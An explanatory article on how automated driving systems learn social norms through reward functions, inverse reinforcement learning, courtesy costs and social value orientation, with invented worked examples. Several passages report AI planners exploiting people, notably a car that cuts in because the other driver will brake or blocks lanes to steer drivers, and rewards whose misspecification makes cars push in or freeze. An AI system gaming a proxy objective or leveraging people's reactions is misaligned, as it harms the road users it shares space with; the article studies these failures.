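# Learning social driving norms from human behaviour, and what goes wrong when the objective is misspecified

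## How a driving norm becomes an objective a machine can pursue

A social driving norm is a shared expectation about how drivers treat other road users, whether or not the law states it. Such norms cover who yields when a lane narrows, how small a gap is too small to merge into, and when to slow down because children are nearby. Automated driving systems, which drive vehicles without a human at the controls, share roads with people who rely on these norms, so developers have to build them in. Engineers can write the behaviour by hand, or let software infer it from how people drive or which drives they say they prefer. Much of the research on inference uses a reward function, a formula that scores situations and actions. The system tries to maximise its total score over time, so if the formula is slightly wrong, the system can score very well while violating the norm.

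According to the review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), human drivers follow both legal and social norms, and a vehicle that follows only the legal ones may confuse the people around it and struggle where drivers have to negotiate.

### Two cars at a four-way stop

Suppose car A approaches a four-way stop from the south and car B approaches from the east, on A's right. B reaches its stop line a fraction of a second after A does. Which car goes first?

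The City of Santa Barbara's *Proper Yielding* (2026), a leaflet for road users, explains that the vehicle that arrives first has the right of way. When two vehicles enter at the same time, section 21800(c) of the California Vehicle Code requires the driver on the left to yield to the one on the right (reprinted in Justia's *2024 California Code*, 2024). The subsection doesn't specify how close together two arrivals must be to count as "the same time", so A goes first if A's lead of a fraction of a second counts, and B goes first if it doesn't.

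The rule also fails to settle who goes first when four cars stop at once, because each must wait for the car on its right. *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes this deadlock in a driving simulator, whose software resolved it by ignoring the priority rule and releasing the cars in the order it had initialised them. Drivers at a real crossing have no such order to follow, so they wave each other on or edge forward. The arrangement also varies by region. *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models know regional driving rules, treats the all-way stop as a distinctive feature of the United States.

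What drivers do at a stop sign can differ from what the law requires. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what most people do. An injunctive norm, called a prescriptive norm from here on, is what people ought to do; for drivers, that means what other people expect of them or the law requires. The psychologists noted that the two are easy to confuse because people often do what they approve of, but they can differ. In one of their experiments, 139 people returned to their cars in a hospital garage and found a handbill under the wiper. Society's disapproval of littering was the same throughout, but 41% dropped the handbill when the researchers had strewn the floor with litter, compared with 11% when the floor was clean.

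Stop signs show a similar split. In *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, Feest observed drivers at three stop signs in Berkeley, California, in the 1960s. When there was cross traffic, 78% came to a full stop. When he excluded cars that had met cross traffic, 15% did. Among all 391 drivers he observed without cross traffic, 62% rolled through very slowly and only 4% kept their speed. Feest suggested that the "living law" permits the rolling stop even though the announced law does not. He also found some sign of social pressure, as 21% of drivers with a passenger stopped fully, compared with 10% of those alone. He acknowledged that three arbitrarily chosen intersections cannot represent all drivers, but NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* reports a comparable pattern. Of more than 2,300 vehicles recorded by cameras at five intersections, about 24% stopped fully and nearly 71% made rolling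 stops.

At an empty crossing, the descriptive norm is to roll through, while the prescriptive norm is to stop. The two mostly coincide when car B is in view. Yielding also varies with the situation. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to give up the right of way when that will help prevent a collision, and to allow extra time for people crossing with small children. *Naturalistic yielding behavior of drivers at an unsignalized intersection* (2023) notes that drivers at crossings without signals may let pedestrians or other vehicles go first even when the drivers have the right of way. Too much yielding can cause confusion. Insurance Journal (2009) reported on a poll about four-way stops in Washington State by the insurer Pemco, whose spokesman described an "awkward go-no-you-go situation" among drivers, most of whom knew the law.

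Knowing the law doesn't help much there because each driver is also guessing what the other expects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a norm requires that people prefer to conform if others do and believe that others will. Car A can therefore get the norm wrong by being too pushy or too polite, since either differs from what B's driver expects.

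### From the crossing to a formula

Engineers describe this problem to a machine in a few standard terms. A state records where both cars are, how fast they are moving and when each one stopped. An action is something the car can do next, such as waiting, creeping or accelerating. A policy is the rule by which an agent, here the driving software, picks an action in each state. The reward function scores each step, and the score for a whole drive is the sum over its steps. Averaging that sum over many drives gives a ranking of every possible policy. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, stress that changing the reward function typically changes the ranking, and therefore which policy is best.

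Researchers often build the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as speed, the gap to the next car or the delay caused to others. Some engineers instead write a cost function, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

There are four ways to supply the objective.

Engineers can write the reward by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a toy example for merging onto a freeway, in which the merging car gets +1 when an action reduces the difference between its speed and the traffic's, and −1 when an action increases it. This reward doesn't account for keeping a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind, so the designer has to keep tuning it.

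Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of human driving, rather than to maximize a reward. A policy that faithfully copied Feest's drivers would roll through most empty crossings.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers from demonstrations the reward function that best explains them, and the car then plans with that reward (the mathematics is in the freeway case). Arora and Doshi argue that a reward carries over to slightly changed surroundings better than a copied policy does. They also say the central weakness is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour, including a useless one that scores everything zero.

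Instead of supplying example drives, people can also watch two drives and say which was better. Software then fits a reward function that gives the preferred drives higher total reward. People can therefore pass on a prescriptive norm even if they break it in their own driving.

A reward function that software learns from demonstrations or judgments, as in the last two methods, goes by the name of reward model.

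Engineers can also write a behaviour directly into the policy, without any learning from people. Johnson (2014), in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, reported that Google's test cars would inch forward decisively when their turn came at a four-way stop, so that other drivers would not try to go first. This behaviour came from a team that wrote software fixes for problems it had met in test drives, although it looks like a habit the cars picked up from human traffic.

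### The four-way stop in numbers

Suppose an engineer writes this reward for car A:

R = progress − a × collision risk − b × delay caused to others

The weight a is the number of points A loses if a collision is certain, and the weight b is the number A loses for each second it delays somebody else. A can push in ahead of B, yield to B and then go, or stay at the line. All the numbers here are invented.

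| Option | Progress | Collision risk | Delay to others (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in | 10 | 0.002 | 4 |
| Yield, then go | 8 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Stay at the line | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pushing in delays B's driver by 4 seconds, because they have to brake and wait. Yielding still delays someone by 1 second, because the cross street is busy and the next driver along it has to slow a little when A goes. With a set at 1,000, pushing in scores 10 − 2 − 4b = 8 − 4b, and yielding scores 8 − 1 − b = 7 − b. Staying put scores 0 whatever b is.

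| Value of b | Push in | Yield, then go | Stay at the line | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 0 | Pushes in |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Yields |
| 10 | −32 | −3 | 0 | Never leaves the line |

The car's behaviour changes at two values of b. Below 1/3 it pushes in, and above 7 it stays where it is. In the bottom row, the penalty for one second of a stranger's time equals the value of the quickest possible crossing. The result is the same at every later gap, so the car waits until the cross traffic ends. Both 0.1 and 1 look like reasonable ways to express that other people's time matters, but the car pushes in at 0.1 and not at 1.

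The delay feature can freeze the car, as can the weight b. The table counts delay only for drivers on the cross street. If it also counted delay for the drivers queuing behind A, staying put would incur a penalty, and a car with b at 10 might well go. An engineer who only lowered b would get the car moving but leave the faulty feature in place.

The same arithmetic shows why it is hard to infer a reward from behaviour. If a doubles to 2,000 and b drops to 0.1, pushing in scores 5.6 and yielding 5.9, so the car yields, just as it did with a at 1,000 and b at 1. Demonstrations from the four-way stop alone therefore could not distinguish this cautious car from the earlier, considerate one. The two cars behave differently in a slow queue, where pushing in annoys people but the risk is zero either way. There the considerate car still yields, by 7 points to 6, while the cautious car pushes in,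 by 9.6 to 7.9.

### A wrong objective, or some other fault

A misspecified objective is a reward that, when maximised, produces behaviour its designers or the public do not want. The formula above is misspecified when b is 0.1 or 10. It is also a proxy reward, which is the reward the software actually optimises in place of the true objective. The true objective here is something like getting across promptly and safely without being a nuisance, and nobody has written that down in full. Besides having a badly chosen weight, a reward can also be misspecified by omitting a feature or counting the wrong one.

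Other faults can produce the same behaviour. With b back at 1, car A should yield. If its sensors miss car B, however, the software counts no risk or delay for going at once and gives that option a score of 10. A then drives into B's path even though its weights are correct. Better sensing fixes this perception error.

Bad behaviour can also come from too little training, even when the sensors work. A policy that met few near-ties in simulation may push in for 4 points because it never learned that waiting earns 6. More training fixes that, but it only makes a car with b at 0.1 push in more dependably. Knox and colleagues make the general point that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. So if the bad behaviour would remain with flawless sensors and unlimited training, the objective is at fault.

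Outsiders can rarely run that test. In 2009 a Google test car could not get through a four-way stop. According to a New York Times account quoted in The Week, it kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely while they kept inching forward. A bystander would have seen exactly the behaviour that b = 10 produces, but the reported cause was the wait for full stops. The International Business Times' *Google's Self-Driving Car* describes a Google car that hit a public bus while trying to merge into the next lane. This looks like pushing in, which a low b would explain, but the car had reportedly expected the bus to yield, so the error was in its prediction.

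A published account sometimes leaves several causes open. MPR News' *Driverless cars not smart enough to handle dumb humans* (2015) quotes a description of a Google car that jerked to the right because an oncoming vehicle was approaching a red light fast. The vehicle stopped in good time. The Google car could have swerved because it overestimated the other vehicle's speed, guessed poorly about whether it would brake, or used a very large a.

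The company holds all the records that would settle such questions: the sensor logs, predicted paths, weights and training history. Even open research has gaps. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward. They tried to describe the reward completely for 10 of the papers, and typically had to write to the authors to do so. Researchers studying a commercial system may have no one to contact, and video of a bad manoeuvre is weak evidence about the objective behind it.

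Nine cases follow. The first, on freeway lane changes, tests whether an algorithm can recover a weight like b from recordings of ordinary driving. The second tests whether that weight can be estimated for each driver using social value orientation, a measure of how a person weighs their own outcome against another's, written as an angle. The third combines a task reward with a learned norm reward to test whether a car can be courteous and still pursue its destination. The fourth, a study of human preferences, tests what people's judgments add to data on how they drive. The fifth, on Tesla's rolling stops, examines a common habit that conflicts with the law. The sixth uses published hand-written rewards to show what happens when a system optimises a reward that contains small mistakes. The seventh tests whether conventions can arise without human data through self-play, which is training in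 simulation where copies of the same agent supply the other traffic. The last two cases concern Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, on public roads. Its move from timid to assertive driving tests how far a car should adopt human habits, and its school bus recall tests a norm that leaves very little room for judgment.

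## Courtesy inferred from freeway lane changes

On a busy freeway, an automated car can often change lanes only by moving in front of another driver. If its software treats that driver as a moving obstacle, the car has to wait for a large gap. Software that predicts how the driver will react can merge sooner, but it can also exploit the reaction, for instance by cutting in because the other driver will brake. Nothing prevents this unless the reward function includes the inconvenience to the other driver. Researchers have tried to learn how much weight people give to that inconvenience from recordings of real lane changes.

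### A planner that relies on other drivers to brake

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that predicts how another driver will react to the autonomous car. It assumes this driver chooses actions that maximize their own reward function, which the researchers inferred by inverse reinforcement learning. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that the training data came from a driving simulator. The researchers hand-picked the reward function's features, such as distance to the lane boundaries and to other cars.

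The computation has two nested parts, which co-author Anca Dragan sets out. For every plan the car considers, the software first works out the driver's best response, as Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes it:

driver's response = the actions that maximise R_driver, given the car's plan

It then picks the plan that is best for the car once that response is included:

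car's plan = the actions that maximise R_car, given the driver's response to them

The car carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. The model assumes that the driver takes the car's plan as fixed, so the software doesn't have to solve a full two-player game.

The planner has no rule about cutting in. If the human driver's reward penalises collisions, their best response to a car that has just merged ahead of them is to brake, so merging ahead scores well for the autonomous car. In a poster on the work, Sadigh and colleagues contrast this with a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind. In some odder manoeuvres, the planner's car blocked two lanes to get a driver to move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. Sadigh adds that the car avoided the merge when it detected that the driver was distracted.

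The user study suggested that the car could change people's driving in the ways it planned. Dragan reports that the car earned significantly more reward than when it treated people as obstacles. However, this was the car's own reward, so it could be high even if the other drivers were annoyed.

People also stop giving way after a while. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had participants share simulated roads with a car that used this kind of planner and earned reward for slowing them down. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met the car 36 times, split evenly between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. By the final encounters, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than at the start,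 and the drivers got significantly further along the road. The exception was the online roundabout, where people rarely yielded even at the start.

The planner in that experiment modelled participants as maximising the score shown on their screens, which is what the experiment rewarded. So the likelier fault is the assumption that people will respond to the same move in the same way every time, since drivers learn not to brake for a car that relies on their braking.

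### Charging the car for inconvenience

According to Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, better planning puts more of a burden on the cost function. A selfish cost function did little harm while cars simply kept out of everyone's way, but planners that exploit interaction had begun to cut people off. Sun and colleagues therefore added the other driver's inconvenience to the car's cost:

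C_car = C_self + λ × C_court

C_self covers the car's own safety, speed, comfort and progress. The weight λ, which can be zero or any positive number, sets the price of a unit of inconvenience, much as b did at the four-way stop. The courtesy term itself is

C_court = max(0, C_driver − C_alt)

where C_driver is the other driver's cost after they have responded as well as they can to the car's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost they could have had in some alternative situation.

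The subtraction matters because a driver stuck behind a truck has a high cost whatever the automated car does. Penalizing the car for all of that cost could make it too cautious. The max(0, …) means the car gets no bonus for leaving the driver better off than in the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

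They considered three versions of the alternative:

- **Absent car:** the automated car is not on the road at all.
- **Helpful car:** the automated car does whatever lowers the other driver's cost the most.
- **Unchanged car:** the automated car carries on as before, for instance by holding its speed.

When the other driver only wants to keep a steady speed, all three give the same result. Sun and colleagues simulated such a lane change at one-tenth scale, with both cars starting at 0.85 metres per second. The selfish car merged into a small gap, forcing the other driver to brake. As λ rose, the car left a larger gap, until the other driver could hold their speed. When both cars started at 0.9 metres per second, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind.

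The alternatives give different results when a driver is turning right and the automated car is coming from the driver's left. Suppose the driver's cost is 2 if they turn at once and 6 if they have to wait (these numbers are invented).

| Alternative | Driver's cost in the alternative | C_court if the car goes first | C_court if the car yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent car | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Helpful car | 2 | 4 | 0 |
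| Unchanged car | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If slowing down leaves the car worse off by 3 and λ is 1, the car yields under the absent-car and helpful-car versions. Under the unchanged-car version it goes first whatever the value of λ, because the term λ multiplies is zero. The simulated cars behaved the same way.

Choosing the alternative therefore means deciding what the other driver was entitled to, and tuning λ can't make up for a bad choice. The unchanged-car version doesn't penalise a car that was already bearing down on the junction for carrying on. The absent-car version has the opposite weakness, because it penalises any delay the car causes, so with a large λ the car at the four-way stop could still freeze at its line.

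With a high λ, the automated car also behaved strangely on a two-way road where an obstruction blocked its lane. It backed up to hold off a third vehicle until the oncoming driver had passed. Its cost function counted courtesy only to the oncoming driver, so delaying the third vehicle was not penalized. Sun and colleagues concede that this behavior may not be practical on real roads.

### Recovering the weights from recorded driving

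Sun and colleagues next used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (Ziebart et al., 2008) to test whether people drive as if C_court were part of their own cost function.

The software first adds up the weighted features along a trajectory, which is the path of a car over time, to get the trajectory's cost, C. People don't always take the cheapest trajectory, so the method gives each one a probability:

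P(trajectory) = exp(−C) / Z

Z, the sum of exp(−C) over all the trajectories the driver could have taken, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely. Of the many probability distributions that would reproduce the average feature values in the recordings, this one has the highest entropy, which means it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

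Suppose ten drivers merge in front of or behind another car, with these invented numbers:

| Merge | Own delay | Inconvenience to the other driver | Drivers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Take a wider gap | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Go in behind | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The drivers caused an average inconvenience of 1.2. To keep the example short, fix the weight on own delay at 1 and learn only λ, the weight on inconvenience, starting from 0. The three merges then cost 1, 2 and 4, which gives them probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The predicted average inconvenience is 2.38, about twice what the drivers caused, so λ has to go up. The update is

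new weight = old weight + step size × (predicted average − observed average)

The bracket is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so a small change of weight in its direction makes the recorded driving more probable. (For a reward instead of a cost, the two averages swap places.) With a step size of 0.5, λ moves from 0 to 0.59, then to 0.83, and settles near 1.01, where the predicted average is also 1.2 and the gradient is zero. The full method updates every weight this way until all the feature averages match.

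A real merge has infinitely many possible trajectories, so Z becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Sun and colleagues approximated it by assuming that each recorded merge had the lowest cost of any nearby trajectory and fitting a quadratic curve to the cost around it, which gives an integral with a known solution.

### The test on Interstate 80

The recordings came from the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) dataset, whose makers filmed freeway traffic from the tops of surrounding buildings. Sun and colleagues selected 153 lane changes to the left on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They used 100 to fit the weights and kept 53 for testing.

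The researchers fitted two cost functions to the same 100 lane changes. The selfish one had features for departure from the speed limit, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), steering rate, distance to the target lane and closeness to surrounding cars. The courteous one had all of these plus C_court. For each of the 53 test cases, the software planned a lane change under each cost function, and they measured the average distance between the planned path and the real driver's.

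The paths planned with the courtesy feature were closer to the real ones than those planned without it. Sun and colleagues call the improvement significant, but they give the errors only as a plot, with no values or test statistics. *Intelligent and High-Performance Behavior Design of Autonomous Systems*, Sun's doctoral thesis (2019), presents the test in the same form, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The courteous paths also left more room for the driver behind than the selfish ones did.

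The courteous cost function also fitted the training data better, but this is weak evidence because an extra feature can improve that fit even if it is meaningless. The 53 held-out lane changes are a fairer test, but they come from the same freeway and involve the same kind of manoeuvre, so they can't show that the weights would apply on a city street.

### What the courtesy weight can mean

The result supports the claim that a cost function with this feature predicts drivers' lane changes on Interstate 80 better than one without it. This is not enough to conclude that the drivers care about each other.

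As with the cautious and considerate cars at the four-way stop, different motives can produce the same lane changes. Suppose that each merge open to the ten invented drivers carries some risk of being hit from behind: 0.3 for cutting in close, 0.1 for the wider gap and 0 for going in behind. These risks are a tenth of the inconvenience figures, so a driver who puts a weight of 1 on inconvenience and ignores risk penalises each merge by the same amount as a driver who puts a weight of 10 on risk and ignores inconvenience. No number of lane changes with these figures can distinguish kindness from self-protection. Merges that delay only a driver several cars back, who could not hit the merging car, would distinguish them.

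Real features overlap less neatly, but the problem remains. The safety feature in the Interstate 80 test depended only on distance, so it treated a car closing fast from behind the same as one keeping pace. The courtesy feature, C_court, does reflect closing speed, because it depends on how the other driver has to respond. It may have improved the predictions partly by supplying that missing information. Sun and colleagues tested the model with and without the courtesy feature, but comparing it with a better safety feature would have been more informative. Drivers may also leave room because other people expect it of them, whatever they feel about it.

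The fitted weights show how differently two cost functions can describe the same 100 lane changes.

| Feature | Weight in the selfish cost | Weight in the courteous cost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to target lane | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Departure from speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Steering rate | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Courtesy | not included | 98,900 |

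Adding courtesy cut the weight on speed by a factor of about 106 and raised the weight on jerk by a factor of about 116. The first column describes people who are very particular about their speed, and the second describes people who dislike abrupt movements. If one additional feature can do this, another might rearrange the weights again. (The features have different units, so 98,900 does not mean that drivers put strangers far ahead of themselves.)

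Human error also distorts the weights. The exponential formula allows for mistakes, but only as random scatter in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Real mistakes often have a pattern. Dragan gives the example of a person who takes a mug from a robot in whatever way is comfortable at that moment and then has to change their grip to put it down. On the road, some drivers cut in because they didn't check their mirror. Suppose the two invented drivers who cut in close did so for that reason. Without them, the average inconvenience falls from 1.2 to 0.75 and the fitted λ rises from about 1.0 to about 1.6, so including them makes the group seem less considerate than the other eight drivers are.

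Using one λ for all drivers also blends patient drivers with pushy ones, so some researchers estimate a social value orientation for each driver instead. Sun expects courtesy to depend on a driver's position too, since drivers who have the right of way would most likely care less about courtesy than drivers who don't.

Even a perfect estimate of λ would be a descriptive norm, a measure of how people drive rather than how a car should. Sun and colleagues say that inverse reinforcement learning might produce a good model of human drivers without establishing what the car ought to optimise, and that the right trade-off remains hard to set. They suggest that designers could set λ higher than people do, particularly for cars with no passengers. Lane-change recordings can't establish how much higher it should be. Finding that out requires asking people what they want, for instance by having them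 compare drives.

### Options the driver never had

The sum Z runs over all the trajectories the driver could have taken, so someone has to specify that set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when software assumes the wrong choice set, meaning the set of options a person chose from. The software can then draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible choice.

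Suppose several drivers, one after another, have to change lanes to reach an exit. Going in behind would mean missing it, at an own delay of 8. There is a wider gap further ahead, but a tall truck hides it from them. Each driver therefore has two options:

| Option | Own delay | Inconvenience | Cost when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in close | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Miss the exit | 8 | 0 | 8 |

These are considerate people with a λ of 1, and under the exponential formula 98% of them cut in. The average inconvenience is 2.95.

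A rooftop camera has a clear view of the wider gap, so the software adds it to the choice set, with an own delay of 2 and an inconvenience of 1. Nearly every driver now appears to have rejected a usable gap to save one unit of delay. Even with λ at 0, the formula predicts an average inconvenience of only 2.46. The observed average is higher, so the update lowers λ below zero until it settles at about −1.3, which implies that the drivers prefer to inconvenience others.

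Sun and colleagues allow no negative λ, so a learner with their restriction would stop at 0. That value still produces rude driving in the ordinary merge from the earlier table, where the wider gap is in plain view. With λ at 1, the wider gap has the lowest cost, at 3 against 4 for either of the others. With λ at 0, cutting in has the lowest cost, at 1 against 2 and 4, so the car cuts in even though the drivers it learned from were not rude.

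Some mistakes about the choice set do no harm. If the software had wrongly included a full stop in the lane, an option with a very low reward, the estimate would hardly have changed, because the formula gives that option almost no probability. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* sorts the possible mismatches into classes and finds that they differ meaningfully in how they affect the inferred reward and the resulting performance, and that some neither help nor hurt on average.

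The Interstate 80 test approximates Z by comparing each recorded merge mainly with slight variations on the same merge, so it hardly accounts for the larger decision of whether to go ahead of the other car or behind it. Sun later modelled merging from a ramp in two layers, with that decision first and the steering and acceleration second. The test also used only recordings of completed lane changes. Drivers who stayed in their lane out of consideration for somebody else, who may have been the most courteous, are therefore missing from the data.

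Dragan recommends that a robot remain uncertain about the reward and update its estimate as it observes people. This helps when two sets of weights explain the data equally well, because the software can keep both as candidates. It doesn't help with the hidden gap, because every update uses the same faulty choice set, so each driver who cuts in there makes the software more certain of the wrong answer.

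The car can also act in order to learn. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had their car probe drivers, for instance by inching forward at an intersection to see whether it could go. They report that this revealed traits such as driving style and attentiveness significantly better than passive observation. An automated car could also use a probe to make sure that a driver has an option. If it drops back and opens a gap right beside the driver, the software has better grounds for assuming that the driver could have taken it.

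## Measuring how much a driver cares about others

The single courtesy weight fitted to the Interstate 80 data can't show how drivers differ from one another. Psychologists measure such differences with social value orientation, an angle calculated from how people say they would allocate rewards between themselves and another person.

*RACE-SM* (2024), a study of automated merging from ramps, traces the angle to a ring proposed by Griesinger and colleagues. A person's own reward runs along the horizontal axis and the other person's up the vertical one. The angle θ gives the direction in which the person would most like to move:

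utility = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × other's reward

At 0° the other person's reward has no weight, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. Below 0° the sine is negative, so the person gains when the other loses. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gives the usual cut-offs. People above 57.15° are altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° are prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° are individualistic (or egoistic), and those below −12.04° are competitive. According to *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019), about 50% of people are prosocial and 40% individualistic, so a model that treats every driver as selfish should predict traffic badly.

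### The same merge at three angles

Suppose a driver on a ramp wants to join the highway. Another driver, in the nearest lane, can hold their speed, ease off to open a gap, or brake hard. The rewards in this example are invented.

| Option | Own reward | Ramp driver's reward | Utility at 0° | Utility at 45° | Utility at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8.5 | 2 |
| Ease off | 8 | 8 | 8 | 11.3 | 8 |
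| Brake hard | 3 | 10 | 3 | 9.2 | 10 |

The egoistic driver holds their speed, the prosocial driver eases off, and the altruistic driver brakes hard. The best option changes at about 18° and 68°, so a driver who eases off could have any angle in between. A competitive driver at −45° would also hold their speed, so we can't tell from this merge whether a driver who does so wants the ramp driver to lose or just doesn't care.

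Dividing the utility by cos θ leaves own reward + tan θ × other's reward. So tan θ plays the same role as λ in the courtesy cost. It is 0 at 0° and 1 at 45°, and it grows without limit towards 90°. The angle also depends on how the engineer scores the two rewards. If the engineer doubled all the ramp driver's figures, easing off would have the higher utility from about 9° instead of 18°, although the driver would be no kinder.

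A single angle also can't fully describe a driver's temperament. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Valiente, Toghi and colleagues, 2022) points out that a selfish driver may drive cautiously to protect himself. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) argues that the angle doesn't distinguish purely selfish drivers from reckless ones, who care little about anyone, including themselves.

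### Estimating the angle from a car's movements

Schwarting and colleagues treat driving as a game in which every driver maximises the utility above. They learned the reward functions by inverse reinforcement learning from NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101. Each driver's best plan depends on what the others do, so the software has to compute all the plans together.

In the planner built by Sadigh and colleagues, the automated car leads and the human driver responds. Schwarting and colleagues think that order can suit a four-way stop, where the first car to arrive leads, but in much other traffic it is unclear who leads. In their game, all drivers therefore choose at once, and the software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. The software could find one by letting the drivers revise their plans in turn until nobody wants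 to change, but that may take too many rounds. The researchers instead combined the drivers' separate problems into a single optimisation, with constraints requiring each plan to be locally the best reply to the others.

A merge can have more than one equilibrium. If the ramp driver goes and the highway driver opens a gap, neither may want to change, and the same may be true if the ramp driver waits and the highway driver holds their speed. A local search can find one equilibrium while the real drivers settle on the other.

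To estimate a driver's angle, the software predicts a path for each candidate angle and compares it with the path the driver takes. It assigns higher probabilities to angles whose predictions match more closely. Suppose the predictions for 0°, 45° and 90° miss the real path by 4, 1 and 5 metres. If the three angles start out equally likely and the errors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the probabilities are 13%, 83% and 4%. The software repeats this as the driver moves.

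The method works only while the cars affect each other, because otherwise every angle predicts nearly the same path. In one simulated merge, the other car had a true angle of 80°. The estimate was poor at first, converged quickly on the true value as the automated car neared the end of its lane, and drifted away after the merge. Valiente and colleagues consider it almost impossible to infer a real driver's social preferences during a short encounter, such as two vehicles meeting at an intersection.

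### What the angle adds to prediction

Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 recorded merges from a highway ramp into congested traffic. In the baseline model, each driver treats the other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Model | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.0 |
| Game in which every driver is egoistic | 0.947 |
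| Game with the best fixed angle for each interaction | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle re-estimated during the merge | 0.753 |

The 25% improvement reported by Schwarting and colleagues compares the last row with the first, so part of it comes from the game and not from the angle. Re-estimating the angle cuts the error by about 20% compared with the egoistic game. Both figures are for squared error. After taking the square root, the typical distance between the predicted and actual positions falls by about 13% from the baseline, which is still useful for predicting whether a gap will open.

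Re-estimating the angle helps, but it is unclear what the angle measures. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, the highway driver first looks egoistic and leaves too small a gap. A few seconds later the driver drops back and the estimate turns prosocial. Once the other car is in, the driver closes up and looks egoistic again. Because the estimate changes twice in one merge, it seems to describe what the driver is doing at each moment more than the driver's personality. The driver may have left too small a gap at first only because they noticed the merging car late.

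Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers they merged among (P < 0.002). However, a driver on a ramp has to merge before the ramp ends. If the learned reward function gives too little weight to this, the software will attribute the driver's urgency to competitiveness, much as it misclassified considerate drivers as rude when a truck hid the wider gap.

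In the left-turn test, which was entirely simulated, an automated car had to turn across oncoming traffic that might never have cleared. It predicted that two egoistic cars would not yield, so it let them pass. A third, altruistic car slowed down, and the automated car turned through the gap in front of it. This shows that the planner can use an angle when the other cars actually have one. It leaves open how often a real driver would slow down for some other reason, such as looking for a parking space, and then speed up again.

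### Choosing an angle for the car itself

The algorithm first estimates the other drivers' angles, then chooses the car's own. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a user could set the car's angle, or that it could change with the situation, for instance by becoming more competitive during a merge. They also say a prosocial angle may be desirable for a cooperative car.

Researchers at Northumbria and Durham universities tested what the choice does when a car meets somebody on foot. Crosato, Wei and colleagues, in *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, trained a simulated car by reinforcement learning on a straight road with one pedestrian. The car controlled only its acceleration and had to reach a point 30 metres ahead. The pedestrian had a 90% chance of crossing and sometimes did so without being aware of the car. The reward was

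reward = cos θ × car's reward + sin θ × pedestrian's reward

The car's reward was +30 for reaching its goal and −30 for a collision, plus a bonus for speed. The pedestrian's reward was proportional to their walking speed, but counted only while they were crossing in front of the car. The car's total reward over an encounter was therefore higher the further the pedestrian got across ahead of it.

Crosato and colleagues trained nine policies, at angles from 0° to 80°, and tested each in 100 encounters with the same starting conditions. None of them hit the pedestrian. As the angle rose, the cars tended to take longer and kept a greater minimum distance, and the researchers describe the range as running from reckless to "extremely prudent". The change was not smooth:

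- **Below about 30°**, behaviour barely changed, and the car took the road before the pedestrian could start crossing.
- **At 40°**, the car yielded in one of the two encounters that the researchers plotted and went first in the other.
- **At 50°**, it sped up and slowed down hesitantly. The pedestrian hesitated too, and sometimes neither would commit.
- **Above 60°**, the average time with a crossing pedestrian fell again, because a car that clearly yields ends the stand-off.
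- **At high angles**, the car also slowed down near pedestrians who were not crossing. Nine in ten pedestrians crossed during training, so slowing for all of them would usually have paid off.

A pedestrian may find a partly considerate car harder to deal with than a selfish one, because the selfish car is predictable.

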